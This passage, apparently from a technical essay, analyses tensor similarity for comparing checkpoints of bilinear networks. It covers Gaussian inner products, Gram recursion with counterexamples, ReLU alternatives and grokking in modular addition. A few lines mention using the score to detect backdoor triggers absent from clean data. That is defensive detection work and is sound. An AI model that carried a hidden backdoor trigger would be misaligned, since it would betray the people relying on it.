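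Weight cosine fails the second criterion, and output comparison fails the first. Running both networks on random inputs would remove the need for a dataset, but random sampling converges slowly, especially for high-degree polynomials. For example, if the function is x₁²x₂² and its inputs are standard normal, the average of its square is 9. Estimating that average with a standard error of 1% takes about 1.35 million random inputs, because rare large inputs contribute so much to it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that no measure can meet all three criteria for today's standard networks, so they change the network.

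### From weights to a tensor

An ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each one through a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A bilinear layer has no such function. It combines many of the bilinear units described earlier:

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Here L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Appending a constant 1 to the input lets the layer produce linear and constant terms as well as quadratic ones. Multiplying everything out gives

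f(x)ₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Aₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

The coefficients Aₖᵢⱼ form a tensor, a table of numbers that can have any number of indices (a matrix has two). The tensor has no index h because each coefficient is a sum over the hidden neurons. Reordering the neurons therefore doesn't change the tensor. Neither does multiplying a row of L by 10 and dividing the matching column of D by 10, or replacing one neuron with two half-strength copies. Two layers can therefore be compared through their tensors even if they have different numbers of hidden neurons.

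One redundancy remains, because only the sum of A₁₂ and A₂₁ affects the output. A layer that outputs 6x₁x₂ might have A₁₂ = 6 and A₂₁ = 0, or 5 and 1, or 3 and 3. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) deals with this by splitting each output's matrix of coefficients into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part N, for which Nᵀ = −N. The antisymmetric part contributes xᵀNx to the output. Transposing a number doesn't change it, so xᵀNx = xᵀNᵀx = −xᵀNx, and the contribution is zero.

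Symmetrising a tensor discards its antisymmetric part, here by replacing A₁₂ and A₂₁ with their average. Each quadratic polynomial then has exactly one tensor. The same is true for higher degrees if the averaging covers every order of the indices. For example, the coefficient of x₁²x₂ is then spread equally over positions 112, 121 and 211. Mathematicians call this one-to-one correspondence polarisation.

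Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also need a polynomial form of attention. Standard attention computes a table of scores between positions in the text and turns them into weights with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and so isn't a polynomial. Bilinear attention computes two tables of scores and multiplies them entry by entry, with no softmax. Each table is quadratic in the input, and the information that attention moves between positions is linear in it, so a bilinear attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5 (2 + 2 + 1).

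### The generalised cosine

For two networks with tensors A and B, the score is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where M determines how much each combination of coefficients counts, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A|M|A⟩. The simplest choice of M symmetrises both tensors and then adds up the products of matching coefficients. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the score is 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a cosine equals 1 only when two vectors point in the same direction, so a score of 1 means the symmetrised tensors are positive multiples of each other. Each symmetric tensor corresponds to exactly one polynomial, so the polynomials are also positive multiples of each other.

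The bilinear unit with L and R swapped had a weight cosine of 1/3 with the original, but their tensor similarity is correctly 1. The original unit has a single nonzero coefficient, A₁₂ = 1, and the swapped one has A₂₁ = 1. Symmetrising gives both units ½ in each of these two positions, so their tensors are identical. Changing the sign of D gives a similarity of −1.

The guarantee applies to a classifier's logits, the numbers it outputs before the softmax, not to its probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 10 keeps the similarity at 1 and never changes the top answer, but it turns a 60% probability in a two-class problem into 98%. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can bring the similarity below 1. Subtracting the mean logit from every logit before the comparison would fix this second problem.

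### Gaussian inputs

The functions x₁² and x₂² have no terms in common, so their plain symmetrised score is 0. That seems too low, because neither function is ever negative, and this alone makes their outputs on random inputs somewhat similar.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore prefer a different M, which makes ⟨A|M|B⟩ equal to the average of f(x)·g(x) when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The score is then the cosine of the two networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, calculated exactly, without sampling. For x₁² and x₂², the average product is 1 × 1 = 1, and the average square of each function is the fourth moment of a standard normal variable, 3, so the score is 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3.

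The general formula rests on Isserlis' theorem, by which the average of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all ways of pairing them up. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, it gives

average of f·g = 2 Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ)(Σⱼ Bⱼⱼ)

The first term comes from pairing the inputs of one network with those of the other. The second comes from self-contractions, in which two inputs of the same network pair up. For x₁² and x₂², the first term is 0 and the second is 1. For polynomials of degree n, the formula is

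average of f·g = Σₘ cₘ ⟨τᵐA, τᵐB⟩, where cₘ = [n! / ((2m)!(n − 2m)!)]² × [1·3·5···(2m − 1)]² × (n − 2m)!

where τᵐ stands for m self-contractions within each network and m runs from 0 to n/2, rounded down. At degree 4 the weights are 24, 72 and 9, so leaving out the self-contractions can change the result a great deal.

The table compares the measures on functions of two inputs, with the weight cosine calculated for the most direct implementation of each function.

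| Pair of functions | Weight cosine | Plain symmetrised score | Gaussian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ | 0.33 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x₁² and x₁x₂ | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The highest weight cosine belongs to the last pair, whose outputs have an average product of zero on Gaussian inputs.

Both versions satisfy the guarantee, so they give a score of 1 to exactly the same pairs of functions and differ only in how they score functions that are not equivalent. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless describe the Gaussian version as a stricter notion of equivalence.

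The formula also needs an adjustment for networks with biases, because the constant 1 in the input is not a Gaussian variable. The true Gaussian cosine between the constant function 1 and x₁² is 1/√3, or 0.58, but treating the constant as another Gaussian input would give 1/3.

### Slices and differences

Because a cosine is computed from sums over coefficients, researchers can restrict it to part of a network. Slice similarity uses only the coefficients Aₖᵢⱼ for one output k, such as one class of a classifier. If a classifier has ten outputs of equal norm and one changes into something unrelated while the rest stay the same, the whole-network similarity falls only to 0.9, but the slice similarity for the changed output falls to 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use slices to identify which digit an image classifier forgot and to make the signal from a backdoor clearer.

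Diff similarity compares a network A with the difference between two others, B − C. If C is a checkpoint from before some skill appeared and B one from after, B − C represents what changed, and the score measures how far A points in that direction. No one has to construct the difference as a network, since

⟨A, B − C⟩ = ⟨A, B⟩ − ⟨A, C⟩

and the norm of B − C follows from inner products in the same way. The difference includes everything that changed between the two checkpoints, so the score is only as specific to the skill as the choice of B and C.

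### Computing the score layer by layer

Each added bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree. With 100 inputs, one layer has 10,000 coefficients per output, while three layers have degree 8 and 10¹⁶ coefficients per output. That tensor is too large to store, but calculating the inner product of two such tensors doesn't require storing them.

The method, called Gram recursion, builds on work by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. It works up through both networks together, keeping a matrix G of inner products between the hidden outputs of network A and those of network B. Entry (a, b) measures how similar hidden output a of the first network is to hidden output b of the second, as functions of the original input. G starts as the identity matrix, because each input matches only itself. For every layer, the recursion computes four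 products:

LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ, RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ, LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ, RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ

and combines them into the next G:

G_new = D_A (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) D_Bᵀ

The two terms inside the brackets carry out the symmetrisation. The first matches L with L and R with R, and the second matches L with R. After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is the inner product of the two networks, up to a constant that cancels in the cosine. Running the recursion on A with B, A with itself and B with itself gives the three inner products used in the cosine. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and roughly with the cube of their width.

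For the swapped unit, LL and RR are both 0, while LR and RL are both 1, so G is 0 + 1 = 1. Comparing either version with itself gives 1 + 0 = 1. The score is 1/√(1 × 1) = 1, as before.

Dooms and colleagues used Gram matrices to compare a network with itself and find which hidden directions affect the final output. They studied a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs with 256 hidden dimensions. Each layer had between 83 and 229 effective dimensions when analysed alone, but between 2 and 13 when the analysis included the rest of the network. With the rest of the network included, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

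### Where the guarantee fails for deep networks

The recursion doesn't provide the guarantee for networks with more than one layer. The counterexample below follows from the paper's equations for bilinear layers, though the paper doesn't include it.

Network A computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second. Network B computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in its second. Both output x₁²x₂² for every input, so their similarity should be 1.

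In the first layer, A has two hidden neurons, with L and R both equal to (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. B has one neuron, with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1). Comparing A's two neurons with B's gives:

| | LL | RR | LR | RL | LL × RR + LR × RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² and x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂² and x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

G is therefore zero after the first layer. The second layer only multiplies entries of G, so the final inner product is zero too. Comparing A with itself gives G = 2 for each hidden output and a final inner product of 2 × 2 = 4. Comparing B with itself gives G = 1 and a final inner product of 1 + 1 = 2. The score is 0/√(4 × 2) = 0, even though the two networks compute the same function.

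This happens because the recursion symmetrises only within layers. In the full tensor, the coefficient of x₁²x₂² can occupy six positions: 1122, 2211, 1212, 1221, 2112 and 2121. The first two indices belong to one factor in the second layer's product, and the last two to the other. Network A multiplies x₁x₁ by x₂x₂, so its coefficient occupies only 1122 and 2211, while network B multiplies x₁x₂ by x₁x₂, so its coefficient occupies only the other four. Symmetrising within layers can swap the indices inside a factor, or swap the two factors, but it cannot move an index from one factor to the other. Full symmetrisation would spread both coefficients over all six positions and give a score of 1.

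The printed recursion also leaves out the self-contractions of the Gaussian formula, so even for a single layer it gives x₁² and x₂² a score of 0 instead of the correct 1/3. The complete Gaussian formula would score the two-layer example correctly, since all three inner products equal the average of x₁⁴x₂⁴, which is 9. But adding self-contractions to each layer's step would not fix that example. G would still be zero after the first layer, because the average product of x₁x₂ with either x₁² or x₂² is zero on Gaussian inputs.

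In their appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that they gave up full symmetrisation for deep networks because it would require building the full tensor and would destroy its layered structure. They present the layerwise version as a principled way to compare networks with the same layered decomposition. The counterexample still holds under that restriction, because adding an unused neuron to network B gives it the same shape as network A.

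The error can also go the other way. Let two networks both compute x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ in the first layer. In the second layer, the first network adds up

x₁² × x₁² + 10 (x₁² × x₂²) − 10 (x₁x₂ × x₁x₂)

The last two terms cancel, so its output is x₁⁴. The second network is the same except for a minus sign on the first term, so its output is −x₁⁴. The recursion gives an inner product of −8 + 400 + 200 = 592 between the two networks, and 8 + 400 + 200 = 608 between each network and itself. Their similarity score is therefore 592/608, or 0.97, even though one function is the negative of the other.

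Only half of the guarantee holds for deep networks. A score of exactly 1 still implies that one function is a positive multiple of the other. In a footnote to a post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the recursive computation "a very tight approximation". That may be true of the networks they trained, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run probably split the computation between layers in much the same way. Weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights during training, also discourages large terms that cancel. But the two examples show that no tight bound on the approximation's error holds for all networks.

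This hardly matters for the experiments on modular addition and digit images, because those networks have a single bilinear layer, where symmetrising within the layer is complete. It does matter for the two-layer language model, because if training moves a computation from one layer to another without changing the output, the score can drop and the similarity matrix can show a boundary even though the function stayed the same. Running both checkpoints on a large sample of Gaussian inputs would be a useful check, since the cosine of their outputs doesn't depend on how the computation is split between layers.

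### Which inputs the score represents

Tensor similarity needs no dataset, but the Gaussian version still assumes a distribution of inputs, and that choice affects the score. For example, the functions x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² have a similarity of 0. Recording the first input in units ten times as large turns them into 100z² + x₂² and 100z² − x₂². The first term now dominates both functions, so their similarity rises to 0.9998.

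Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts the similarity of outputs when the actual inputs are not standard Gaussian. They trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions, including uniform, two-peaked, correlated and mostly-zero ones. For each distribution, they trained five networks, saved 14 checkpoints, and compared pairs by tensor similarity and by the cosine similarity of their outputs. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions.

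The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, where the first three numbers were standard Gaussian but the fourth was always −10, so the fourth was practically never the second-highest. The paper attributes the 0.61 correlation to the networks learning never to give the fourth position as an answer, which left tensor similarity counting many weights that had no influence on the result.

The size of the fixed input probably contributed as well. The coefficient of x₄² has weight (−10)⁴ = 10,000 in the inner product of the real outputs, but only 3 in the standard Gaussian formula. So the real outputs depended mostly on coefficients that had little weight in the Gaussian score.

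The eight high correlations are encouraging, but the test was easy. It used four inputs and one layer, so it didn't test the recursion on deep networks. On six of the distributions, the networks reached about 50% accuracy or less, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, so it can't distinguish the largest numbers from the smallest. A correlation over many pairs can also be high because both measures separate untrained networks from trained ones, even if they differ on smaller changes later in training.

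A reader commenting on the post objected that a disproportionate share of the measured difference between two language models would come from their behaviour on random strings. Almost all possible strings are gibberish, and nobody cares much what a model predicts after them. The problem is arguably worse than the reader suggested, since a Gaussian vector doesn't correspond to any string of tokens.

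The research team replied that showing differences on random strings is "a feature (not a bug)", and that M could instead be a covariance matrix from a dataset of interest. Both points have merit, but they conflict. The score can detect a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the data because it counts unfamiliar inputs. A covariance matrix would make the score more relevant to normal use but less sensitive to such triggers. For example, if a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image, its variance is 0 and every coefficient that involves it drops out of the score. The score would then miss a trigger in that pixel, just as a comparison of outputs on clean images would. The guarantee would also no longer hold, because it requires M to give some weight to every direction.

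A covariance also describes only relationships between pairs of inputs, so samples from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of English text would still not resemble English. When tensor similarity shows a boundary between two checkpoints of a language model, the function has probably changed on some inputs, but the boundary alone is weak evidence that it changed on text people would write.

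### How well polynomial networks perform

If polynomial networks performed much worse than standard ones, tensor similarity would be useful only for toy models. Early evidence was mixed. In the 2016 paper *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, bilinear layers lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 40 points compared with purely linear layers. Gated linear units, which pass one of the two weighted sums through a nonlinear function before multiplying, lowered it by another 20 points.

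Bilinear layers did better in transformers. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several types of layer at equal size and computation. The error on held-out text (log-perplexity) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU, a gated layer that many current language models use. All the models still used softmax in attention, so none was a polynomial network as a whole.

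Pearce and colleagues also replaced only the layers between the attention layers, in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but with equal training time their losses were almost the same (1.337 against 1.336). They also converted the existing 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama by gradually removing the nonlinear part of its SwiGLU layers during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of ordinary training, and the gap was still shrinking. Converting a finished model takes less compute than training a new one, but it also changes the model, which is awkward if the aim is to compare the original checkpoints.

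Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, replaced softmax attention as well. Riggs, who is also a senior researcher on tensor similarity, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each. The fully bilinear variant needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Allowing for complications, Riggs estimates the true figure to be between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

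Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters and ran much slower than softmax attention, for which optimised code exists. Riggs left this speed difference out of the comparison. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse, perhaps because the settings had been tuned for softmax at that size. Bilinear attention can also represent fewer attention patterns. The models normalised their queries and keys in a way that isn't polynomial, so tensor similarity doesn't fully cover even these networks.

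Results on images are similar. Dooms and colleagues found that bilinear networks with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks on house-number digits. At a larger scale, *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports polynomial networks that are at least as accurate as comparable standard ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. One with 26 million parameters reached 83.9% accuracy. The polynomial networks processed images more slowly than standard networks of similar size.

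These results make it plausible that polynomial networks perform nearly as well as standard networks at moderate scale. However, they don't help with analysing the checkpoints of an existing model with softmax attention, and the networks tested were all much smaller than a frontier model.

### Attempts for ReLU networks

Other researchers have tried to remove weight-space symmetries while keeping ReLU. A ReLU neuron outputs v × max(0, u·x), where u and v are its incoming and outgoing weights, so it has the scaling symmetry described earlier. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, avoid the problem by following paths from input to output. They multiply the weights along each path and collect the products in a long vector, Φ. Scaling u up and v down by the same factor leaves every product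 unchanged. The distance between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between their path products, and it limits how far apart the outputs can be:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) × ‖Φ_f − Φ_g‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input. This is a guarantee for every input, and the distance itself needs no data. But it only works in one direction, since a small distance proves that the outputs are close while a large one proves nothing. It also requires that no weight has opposite signs in the two networks. One small training step usually meets that condition, but checkpoints thousands of steps apart often won't. Reordering the neurons changes the order of the paths, so that symmetry remains.

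The distance is also hard to compute because the number of paths is enormous. Gonon and colleagues give a fast, exact method for cases such as pruning, where every weight in one network is at least as large in absolute value as its counterpart in the other. For two arbitrary checkpoints, the same method gives only a lower bound on the distance, so it cannot show that the outputs are close. The theory also doesn't cover attention.

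*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) handles both scaling and reordering but requires sampled inputs. The method first rescales every neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and compensates in the next layer. It then records which inputs activate each neuron, meaning that the neuron's output is above zero. The distance between two neurons is the share of inputs that activate only one of them, out of all inputs that activate at least one. Finally, the method pairs the neurons of two layers to minimize the total distance. The two networks must have the same architecture. A neuron that responds to a rare trigger also looks inactive if the sample doesn't contain that trigger.

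A third approach would keep the Gaussian inputs but calculate the average differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which accompanies the paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes a method for a related problem. The method estimates the average output of a randomly weighted MLP (a stack of fully connected layers) on Gaussian inputs, using only the weights. For wide networks, this estimate is more accurate than one from running the network on sampled inputs.

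The numerator of the Gaussian score is also an average over Gaussian inputs, in this case of the product of two networks' outputs. A method like ARC's could in principle estimate this average for networks that aren't polynomial. But ARC's results are for random weights, and the checkpoints worth comparing have weights that have gained some structure from training.

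## Grokking in modular addition

Modular addition is a good first test for a phase-change detector because researchers know what the trained network computes and roughly when each part of the computation forms. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

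### The algorithm that networks learn

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network converts each number into an angle, adds the angles, and checks which answer fits the total. The number a becomes the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/p and the whole number k is a frequency. The algorithm has three steps:

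1. The input weights convert a and b into cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).
2. The middle layers multiply these and combine the products, using cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) and add up the results for all the frequencies in use.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does not have to compute the remainder separately, because adding p to a number turns the angle through k full circles, which leaves the cosine unchanged.

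A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves have the same height, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.59, because no wrong answer is close to the peak of every wave.

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* later argued that networks converge to the same algorithm across architectures, random seeds and training settings. This makes the algorithm a reasonable reference for other networks, although they may use different frequencies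 and learn at a different pace.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and three phases

Test accuracy stays low for thousands of epochs before it rises, so it doesn't show how the network changes during that time. Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track these changes. Both start with a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which writes the logits as a sum of waves in the inputs a and b.

Restricted loss is computed from only the constant term and the waves that the final algorithm uses, so it measures how well the network would do with that algorithm alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with only the five key frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network would do by memorisation alone.

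| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The jump in test accuracy comes during cleanup, after the network has built the general algorithm. Weight decay probably drives both later phases. Memorisation and the Fourier algorithm both solve the training pairs, but the Fourier algorithm uses smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours it and eventually removes the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

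A useful detector should therefore show the long change between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. If it marks only the jump in accuracy, it provides no information beyond the accuracy curve.

Nanda and colleagues could not have used either measure in this form as a warning, because both depend on frequencies that they identified in the finished network. They also acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

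### Tensor similarity across the run

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear version of the network with p = 113. It received both numbers as one-hot vectors, each a list of 113 entries with a 1 at the number's position and 0 elsewhere, for a total of 226 inputs. The network had one bilinear layer with 64 hidden units, followed by a linear output layer. They used 60% of the 12,769 pairs for training and 40% for validation, and trained for 100,000 steps.

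A bilinear layer suits the task because step 2 of the algorithm consists of multiplications. One hidden unit can compute cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) exactly, and four units are enough for one frequency. A layer of 64 units therefore has room for at least 16 frequencies.

The network grokked in the usual way, with validation accuracy jumping from chance to perfect. The similarity matrix has three blocks on the diagonal, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues identify as initialisation, memorisation and the converged solution. But the frequencies in the network's input weights kept changing after the jump in accuracy and settled only near the end of training, at about the time the loss reached its minimum.

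These blocks do not match the three phases of the 2023 study. The study did not treat initialisation as a separate phase, and none of the blocks corresponds to circuit formation alone. The lack of a separate block is expected of a long transition, because checkpoints must resemble each other to form one. The two runs also differed in architecture, training data and weight decay, so the epochs in the table above can't be transferred between them.

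The experiment illustrates the measure better than it tests it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare the matrix with the frequencies in the input weights, but not with restricted or excluded loss. They also show no matrix for weight cosine or outputs for this run, and weight cosine might have produced similar blocks within a single run.

Comparing outputs would also have worked unusually well, because a researcher can run every checkpoint on all 12,769 possible inputs and so miss no difference in outputs. The Gaussian score covers many inputs that never occur. A quadratic function of 226 inputs has 25,651 different second-degree terms, and 12,656 of them multiply two different entries from the same one-hot vector. At least one of those entries is always 0, so almost half of the terms have no effect on the output for any possible input. Changes in these terms can still lower the tensor similarity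 between two checkpoints.

The network also has normalisation layers, according to the paper's appendix. These aren't polynomial, so the score can describe only the network without them.

### What the score misses when logits grow

Tensor similarity does not change under positive scaling. This matters late in training, when a network that already gives the right answers can still lower its loss by assigning them higher probability.

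Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 higher than each of the other 112. The right answer then has a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.56. Doubling every logit raises the probability to 99.5% and cuts the loss by a factor of more than 100, to 0.005, but the tensor similarity between the two networks is exactly 1. Detecting this kind of change requires plotting the size of the logits or the norm of the tensor alongside the matrix.

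Because of the same property, growing confidence would have left the score at 1, so it can't explain the late changes in the bilinear network. Some of the change may still be in the terms that have no effect on real sums, but the shifting frequencies are evidence that training also reorganised the algorithm.

### One phase change or a continuous reorganisation?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that grokking "is not a single phase change but a continuous reorganisation". Nanda and colleagues reached a similar view from their progress measures. Yet the matrix has distinct blocks, which usually indicate a phase change.

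A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose the network computes M + gF, where M is the memorised solution, F is the Fourier algorithm, and g is the strength of the algorithm. Let M and F have equal norms and an inner product of zero, and let g grow tenfold from each checkpoint to the next:

| Strength of the algorithm, g | Similarity to the next checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
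| 1 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.996 |
| 100 | – |

The algorithm grows at the same relative rate throughout, but the similarity score drops only while the algorithm and the memorised solution are of comparable strength. The memorised solution dominates before that, and the algorithm dominates afterwards, so the checkpoints form two blocks with a fairly sharp boundary. Because the score ignores overall scale, shrinking the memorised part M would have the same effect as growing the algorithmic part F. The model is therefore consistent with both cleanup and circuit formation.

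This steady process contains a phase change if the term means a comparatively fast change in what the network computes. That function can change quickly while the underlying mechanism grows gradually, so the blocks are not evidence that the mechanism appeared suddenly. The evidence best supports the conclusion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues for the period after the jump, when accuracy was perfect but the frequencies were still changing.

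### Representation and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) explain the delay by treating the network as two parts. The last linear layer is the readout, and everything before it produces the representation. They argue that the representation improves slowly throughout training, while the readout quickly adapts to the training examples. Test accuracy rises once the representation is good enough to support a readout that also works on new examples.

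Chou and colleagues measured the quality of the representation by its critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly project the activations and still have an even chance of separating the classes with linear boundaries. A lower critical dimension means the classes are easier to tell apart. They tracked it in modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, with three random seeds per setting.

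The critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose, which indicates that the network was already learning useful features before it grokked. About 20% to 80% of the total drop on training data came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and architecture. On test data the share was about 5% to 50%. Meanwhile, the features biased the readout towards updates that fitted the training examples better than the test examples. This bias was largest around the time training accuracy reached 100%, and it faded as the network generalised. It was much smaller in comparison runs that didn't grok.

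The result is evidence against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" account by Kumar and colleagues, in which a network first fits the data with almost fixed features and only later begins to learn new ones. But the share of the improvement on test data that comes before the jump ranges from 5%, where the two accounts predict nearly the same curve, to 50%, where their predictions clearly differ.

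The split between representation and readout is a reason to measure each separately when comparing checkpoints. A whole-network score such as tensor similarity detects a change in either part but doesn't show which one changed. A linear probe, a new readout fitted to the existing representation, can help distinguish them. If the probe does much better on test data than the network's own readout, the representation already contains the information needed for the task.

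Chou and colleagues also used probes to re-examine a known case of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original study had produced the delay in generalization by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. During the delay, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The delay disappeared with ordinary weights and the full training set. A late jump in test accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a network built a general algorithm during the delay.

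### Finding phases without a similarity matrix

Hidden Markov models divide a training run into phases more directly. Such a model assumes that a sequence of measurements comes from a system that moves between a small number of unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. For 40 runs of modular addition with different random seeds, Hu and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as norms, means and variances. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these sequences and used it to assign each checkpoint to a state.

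The result is a "training map" of the states and the routes between them. All runs began in the same state and memorised the training data there. The fastest of three featured runs went directly from that state to the one with low validation loss, while the slower runs passed through one or two extra states. On the fast route, the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations in the first transition. On the slower routes it fell by 0.59 or 2.08, so both smaller and larger drops were associated with a delay.

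Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it converge later. The share of time that each run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variance in convergence time. They say that this result is not a forecast. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the shares cover the whole run, including the time after convergence. If one state contains the converged network, a run that converges late will spend less time in it.

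The detours depended on how the researchers trained the network. When they added layer normalisation and used smaller batches, it converged about 30 times faster, and all runs followed the same route.

ICLR Blogposts applied the same method to a single run, using only weight statistics and no losses, and found three states that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence. But a hidden Markov model divides even a smooth run into states, so a boundary between two states is not by itself evidence of a phase change. For example, Hu and colleagues describe ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as smooth, but the hidden Markov model still split it into a chain of states.

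Weight statistics and tensor similarity also respond to different changes. Norms increase as the weights grow, but tensor similarity is unaffected if the growth only scales up the logits. Flipping the sign of all the output weights negates the function but leaves every norm the same.

The same post describes a method that uses the network's behaviour instead. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the loss on every example in a fixed part of the validation set. They plotted the run as a path along the first two principal components of these lists. The path turned exactly when validation loss dropped, which is a useful check that the method works but adds no information to the loss curve. The method is more useful when a network learns different groups of examples at different times and the average loss doesn't show this.

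### Describing a transition and warning of one

All of these methods describe a run after the fact. A block in a similarity matrix becomes visible only once enough later checkpoints resemble each other and differ from the earlier ones. A method that warns of a jump in accuracy must use only the checkpoints saved so far, and it must give no warning in runs where no jump is coming.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes a warning signal based on activations. The signal is the average squared distance between class centres divided by the average squared spread within classes, measured on held-out examples at the layer before the readout. It triggers a warning when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the warning came 950 ± 250 steps before the network grokked. The weight norm, the obvious alternative, crossed its own threshold about 450 steps after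 grokking. In one run of modular addition, the ratio gave its warning 400 steps before grokking.

All eight runs grokked, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from them. The alarm also depends on a baseline at step 3,000, which suits networks that grok at around step 5,000 but might come too late for faster ones. The distance ratio's advantage over the weight norm may be specific to the task. On a harder problem, combining permutations of five objects, the distance ratio gave 14,800 steps of warning, compared with 12,600 for the weight norm.

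Curvature is another candidate signal of grokking. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, applies two training updates in both possible orders and measures the distance between the resulting weights. The order makes no difference on a flat loss surface. This distance began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in four arithmetic tasks that the networks grokked, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold in two tasks on which they never generalised.

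*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates the onset of the same signal to when it exceeds both 10 times its baseline and a fixed minimum. A 30-fold increase meets the first condition, so only the fixed minimum could prevent a false alarm.

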